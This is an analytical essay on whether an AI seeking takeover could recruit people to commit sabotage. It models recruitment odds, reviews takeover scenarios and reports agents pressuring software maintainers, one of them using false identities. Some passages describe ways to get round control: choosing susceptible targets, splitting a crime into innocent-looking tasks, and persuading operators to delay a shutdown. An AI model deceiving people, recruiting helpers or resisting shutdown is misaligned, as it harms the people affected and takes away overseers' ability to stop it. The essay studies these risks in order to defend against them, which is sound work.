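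One of the few people known to have balked at an agent's errand did so because it was an advertisement. His experience also makes it hard to say who was doing the hiring, since people with products to sell were behind the agents. We have no reliable count of how many jobs people have completed for agents or refused, so we can't calculate a conversion rate. Membership numbers would not help much, because signing up is free and commits nobody to a task.

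Even a much busier market would mostly supply people who can go only where the public can go. That is enough for photographs and deliveries and, as the Russian and Israeli recruits show, for burning cars and railway cabinets. But someone hired for an afternoon cannot walk into a water plant and disable a pump. An agent could still split a larger job into small, innocent-looking tasks and hire many people to do them. Milgram's participants took on minor tasks readily, so this may be a bigger concern than affection. Even then, a person at the chokepoint would have to carry out the last task.

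### What a chatbot with an aim might change

Most of the people who acted out of attachment to a chatbot were in serious difficulty. Chail was psychotic by the time he reached Windsor, Wongbandue was confused, and Gavalas's marriage was ending. Their plans also made little sense. Gavalas went to seize a robot and Wongbandue went to see a woman, neither of which existed. None of these people had access to a power switch, a control room or anything else that many people depend on. The cases show that attachment to an AI can precede a dangerous act, and in Gavalas's case it may have been a main cause. None of them involved an AI getting a capable employee to damage something important.

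Such acts are also extremely rare. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots regularly, and a list of the known cases would fit on a page. But, as with the Russian fires, the number of people who acted means little without the number who were asked. Nobody knows how many users chatbots have sent somewhere, so we cannot say whether Gavalas was one of ten who got such instructions or one of ten thousand.

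No capable AI system is known to have tried to win someone's love in order to get physical damage done. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that AI is "not an entity with a self purpose or agenda". If that is true of the chatbots in these cases, they made their requests without planning to, and their failures are weak evidence that cultivation would also fail for a system that had an aim and chose its targets.

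The Gavalas case gives this reply some support. If the complaint is accurate, he was at the right place at the right time with weapons, and his mission failed because Gemini had made up the truck. A system deliberately pursuing a real aim would have named a real truck, and it would not have reminded him that it was a language model or given him a crisis line number. Google relies on those reminders in its defence.

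However, the state that made Gavalas so compliant would have made him nearly useless for sabotage at a chokepoint. He quit his job in late September, days before he died. A technician who quit would lose her access to the building, and one who began to talk about secret agents and a wife inside a computer would worry her colleagues. A handler would need someone devoted enough to commit sabotage but still able to keep working normally. This combination is possible, because Gabriele Gast kept up a double life for two decades and Shan Hanes ran his bank while he was emptying it. But what they did looked like office work, and no chatbot is known to have produced anyone like them.

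AI agents have pressured people outside the laboratory at least twice. Both times the person was a software maintainer, who decides what code goes into a program. In February 2026, an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, in a blog post after he rejected its code. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent in one of its tests had used false identities to pressure another maintainer, who rejected its code.

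The false identities weaken the claim that AI systems never deceive strangers on purpose, while the refusals are mildly reassuring about how strangers respond. But there were only two refusals, and both agents were seeking changes to software, not a physical act, and had not spent months building affection. Maintainers can also read and test code no matter who sends it, so they don't need to trust the sender. Many other targets lack that advantage. A technician who gets an urgent warning about a pump, for example, may have no similar way to check it.

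## Which human acts an AI takeover would need

According to premise 4, a takeover needs particular people to knowingly commit sabotage. Takeover scenarios mostly describe easier acts.

### Helpers in the takeover scenarios

Holden Karnofsky describes many of the things people might do for an AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks whether AIs could defeat humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. The AIs he describes need not be smarter than people, but he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. People could still turn off the servers, so to be safe the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without interference.

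AIs attempting a takeover might need human allies. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit them by manipulation, deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment once AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, making it harder for the authorities to notice a problem. People might also help manufacture robots with hidden back doors, knowingly or not, and AIs might use threats to make a political leader or the head of an AI company cooperate. Karnofsky calls this sketch speculative, and some versions of it need no allies. For instance, AIs could rent servers by posing as ordinary customers, or deceive the company running them about what its own servers were doing.

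Yudkowsky and Soares imagine fewer helpers in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, where they write that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". The idea goes back to an older story by Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, quoted in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. In the story, an AI that has made a scientific breakthrough orders materials by email and finds one person "who can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing them. The helper could be almost anybody and need not understand what the mixture is for.

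MIRI had asked its readers for other routes, and some of their answers required even less of people. One reader suggested that an AI could build a successful, legitimate business. Another imagined it posing online as thousands of people, and as a private investor who pays for useful projects. A third described an AI whose advice was so good that organisations fell behind if they ignored it. The people in these scenarios do their jobs, accept investment or take advice, and have no reason to suspect that they are helping a takeover.

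No employee knowingly breaks a machine in any of these scenarios. One reason may be that breaking something gives little control over it. A reader of MIRI's request noted that the Stuxnet computer worm had allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but that nobody could have used it to run Iran's nuclear programme.

So premise 4 is false as a general statement about the takeovers these writers describe. However, their AIs avoid needing sabotage by doing other very difficult things, such as inventing new weapons, making huge sums of money or hiding from their own developers. The premise is much more plausible for an AI that could not do these things, because it might still have to deal with the people who could turn it off.

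### Doubts about the scenarios

Critics of these scenarios object that turning a clever design into new technology takes specialised factories, raw materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from first design to large-scale production. If new weapons are anything like this, the AI would need many skilled people for years, rather than two assistants in a laboratory. Any of those people might start to ask what they were building.

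Critics also doubt that an AI could lead large numbers of people. Napoleon's followers were loyal to him partly because of his presence and his victories, and an AI that people know only through a screen may not inspire the same loyalty. A human front man could supply the presence, but the AI would then depend on him. Governments could also freeze the AI's bank accounts. The usual reply is that some people have ruled from behind the scenes without holding office. An AI that ran a company well could also offer wages and success, which many people want more than they want an inspiring leader.

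One of MIRI's readers argued that an AI chief executive might negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and order them to mass-produce nerve gas. People follow a manager's orders within the limits of the manager's role, so an AI running a company could get ordinary work from employees but would struggle to get them to commit sabotage knowingly. It could well get them to commit sabotage disguised as ordinary work. If a maintenance firm tells the technician to switch off a pump for repairs, she has little reason to refuse, whether or not an AI runs the firm.

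It is harder to say whether human limits would apply to a persuader much more intelligent than any person. Sceptics point out that a superhuman chess program with half its pieces missing will lose to a mediocre player. They think being limited to text is a similar handicap when the listener can close the laptop. Hypnotists seem to need suggestible subjects and cannot make them do just anything.

The opposing argument is that ordinary people sometimes do terrible things, so there may be circumstances in which almost anyone would. A system with enough information about a person might be able to convince her that she was in those circumstances. But it would have to infer a great deal about her from messages alone, and people's behaviour may be too chaotic for even a very intelligent system to steer precisely. No experiment has tested such a system.

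A more modest possibility is that an AI is about as persuasive as the best human leaders but can give each of a million people its full attention. Its main advantage would be how many people it could approach rather than how likely each approach was to succeed.

Another of MIRI's readers complained that without stated limits on technology or the AI's motives, the request was simply for scary stories. The same complaint applies to scenarios that set no limits on persuasion. If a writer assumes an AI can talk anyone into anything, the AI will find all the helpers it needs, but we can't learn from the scenario how hard they would be to find.

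### Paid work, disguised sabotage and knowing sabotage

The table sorts the acts in these scenarios by what the helper would understand. The last row is the act that premise 4 refers to, and it does not come from the scenarios.

| Act | Kind | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent servers or buy property for an unseen client | Ordinary paid work | Almost anyone |
| Handle materials for a project with a false explanation | Disguised, though the harm comes later | Anyone with access to a suitable laboratory |
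| Build robots with hidden back doors | Disguised, or knowing if the builders are allies | Engineers and factory staff |
| Give in to threats as a political leader or chief executive | Knowing cooperation, not necessarily physical | One of a few people |
| Disable a power switch or let someone into a locked facility | Knowing sabotage at a chokepoint, or disguised if a false order explains it | A handful of employees |

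Ordinary paid work is the easiest kind of human help to get. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that security planners have long assumed that attackers must find human helpers through slow channels, such as dark-web forums or personal contacts. RentAHuman removes much of that difficulty. It reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks of its launch, though registrations don't show that anyone has completed a job. The study compares the platform, which could let software hire people for errands, to services that let software pay people to solve the visual puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

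Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that accidentally caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

Krook compares an AI that splits a crime into innocent-looking jobs to the mastermind in a heist film, who alone knows the whole plan. He proposes that people who take such jobs should be strictly liable for commonly known risks, meaning liable whatever they intended. This might make them ask more questions about a strange parcel, but it would do little to make them question a server rental that looks like any other.

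Disguised sabotage is harder to obtain, but people have committed it for strangers on the telephone, as in the Russian fires. Experiments on persuasion suggest that listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies of political attitudes, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones.

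A technician knows far more about her own pumps than most people know about government policy, so she may be harder to fool. But relying on her to spot the lie alone would be unwise. She is safer if she can check the story with someone else, as the nurses in the second hospital study could.

The hardest act to get from a person is knowing sabotage at a chokepoint. No remote-only handler is known to have got a chosen employee to knowingly damage a protected facility, though handlers seem to have rarely tried.

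### A model of many approaches

A simple model shows how much it matters whether the AI needs a particular person. Suppose that each person the AI approaches decides independently, carrying out the act with probability p = 0.1 per cent, reporting the approach with probability r = 5 per cent, and otherwise doing nothing.

Nobody has measured p or r for sabotage. The figure for p is higher than the rate of fires per fraudulent transfer in Russia, but lower than the rate of fires per victim asked would be if callers had asked only one victim in a hundred to start a fire. The figure for r is a guess.

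If the AI approaches 1,000 people at once, it has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one act, but it should expect about 50 reports. A handler who is out of reach of the police and doesn't care which relay cabinet is burned might accept this.

Now suppose the AI approaches people one at a time and the first report ends the effort. People who do nothing don't affect the outcome, which depends on whether someone acts before anyone reports. The chance of that is p/(p + r), or 0.1/5.1, about 2 per cent. On average, someone acts or reports after about 20 approaches, so having a million more people on its list would hardly help the AI.

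If only one named person can do what the AI needs, the AI's chance of success (p) is 0.1 per cent, and that person is 50 times as likely to report the approach (r, 5 per cent). If two named people must both act, the chance of success is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The table gives these results, and those for p ten and a hundred times higher, with r fixed at 5 per cent.

| What the AI needs | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
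|---|---|---|---|
| At least one act from 1,000 people, reports ignored | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| An act before the first report | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| At least one act from five people, reports ignored | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| An act by one named person | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Acts by two named people | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

When p rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an AI that can use anyone goes from probable success to near certainty. An AI that needs one named person becomes ten times more likely to succeed but still fails 99 times in 100. If it needs two named people, its chance rises a hundredfold, but it still fails 9,999 times in 10,000. The last column is more worrying, because a one in ten chance of getting past a chokepoint would be far too high if a takeover could follow.

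So a water plant's control room is protected because an AI has few people to ask for help there, but almost anyone could arrange the server rentals in Karnofsky's scenario.

Ordinary jobs also give people little reason to report them. If half of the people offered one accept it, and one in a thousand reports it as suspicious, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that somebody will accept before anybody reports it.

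### How far the numbers could move

Greater skill at persuasion would raise p, though perhaps not tenfold. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, AI changed political opinions nearly three times as much as ordinary members of the public did (12.9 points against 4.7 on a 100-point scale). None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. If the same skill tripled p to 0.3 per cent, the chance of an act before the first report would rise from 2 to about 6 per cent. The chance that two named people would both act would be nine in a million.

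People's opinions on government policy are a weak guide to whether they would commit sabotage. Some people may have no initial willingness to commit it, which would leave an AI nothing to multiply. The effects in these experiments also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A handler who talks to a target every day could keep renewing the effect, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make it grow.

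The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts. An AI trying to persuade a water plant technician would be competing with her colleagues and family, though after months of messages it would no longer be a stranger to her.

Choosing the right people could matter more than persuading them better. Suppose that ten people in a thousand each have a 10 per cent chance of acting and the rest never would. The average is still 0.1 per cent. An AI that could identify those ten from their online writing, and approached only them, would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one to act. It would also expect an average of 0.5 reports, instead of the 50 expected from approaching all thousand. Scam syndicates already look for targets with money, and an AI might look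 for people with grievances in the same way.

This advantage is much smaller when only five people can reach the switch, because possibly none of them is suitable. Some recruits who seem willing may be police officers, as several would-be attackers in Hamid and Ariza's database discovered.

The AI might get round the shortage by first finding a willing person and then helping them get a job at the plant. Rodney Wilkinson went back to his job at Koeberg to plant the bombs, so the idea is plausible. It would take time, and the employer's background checks would give the plan more chances to fail, but it means the number of people who can reach a switch is not completely fixed.

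Ignored reports would help the AI as much as better persuasion, because the chance that an act comes first depends only on the ratio of p to r. If only one report in ten leads to any action, r effectively falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance rises from 2 to 17 per cent, as it does when p rises tenfold. Employers who want to protect a chokepoint can do little about how persuasive an AI is, but they can make reports easy to file and take them seriously.

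It also matters whether a target who reports the approach can end the recruitment. In Russia, the police arrested the people who set the fires, but the callers stayed out of reach. An AI company that learned its own model was recruiting helpers could turn that model off, but copies on servers the company did not know about would be as hard to reach as the callers. An AI could also approach all its targets at once, so that any reports came too late. This would be difficult with cultivation because it takes weeks or months, and a target who became suspicious early could raise the alarm before the AI had asked the others for anything.

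The model also assumes that people decide independently, and they may not. If 100 people have seen through a false story, the next 900 probably will too. Suppose the AI's approach has a one in ten chance of working at all. If it works, each person has a 1 per cent chance of acting, and if it doesn't, nobody acts. Each person's overall chance of acting is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one act from 1,000 people falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. The chance that two named people both act instead rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, because an approach that persuades one of them is more likely to persuade the other.

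### Requiring two people

The figure of one in a million may therefore overstate how safe a two-person rule is. Two technicians at the same plant have the same managers and may have the same complaints about them. If a forged order from head office persuades one, the other may well believe it too. If the second has a 50 per cent chance of going along once the first has agreed, the AI's chance of persuading both is 0.05 per cent, half the 0.1 per cent chance it would have if it needed only one.

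The rule should work better against knowing sabotage. A technician who has secretly agreed to wreck a pump has to deceive her colleague or ask for help, and the colleague may report her or talk her out of it. Similarly, the refusals of other teachers led most of Milgram's participants to stop. The second person helps most against a false order if they check it separately, for example by calling head office on a number they already have.

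A cause that both people believe in would weaken the rule in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many users demanded the return of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, after OpenAI switched it off. Complaining about the loss of a chatbot is far less extreme than damaging a machine for its sake. But if the staff of a data centre came to believe that turning off a system was wrong, p could rise for all of them at once.

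When people must press a switch to stop an AI, such staff could help it just by waiting, without breaking anything. A delay can look like caution, and is much easier to excuse afterwards than a broken pump. Requiring two people to agree to a shutdown can make it easier for the AI to avoid being shut down. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of persuading each of two operators to wait, independently of the other. If either can shut it down alone, it must persuade both, so its chance of success is 25 per cent. That rises to 75 per cent if both must agree, because it then needs to persuade only one. A data centre would therefore do better to require two people for a dangerous act but let any one operator shut the system down.
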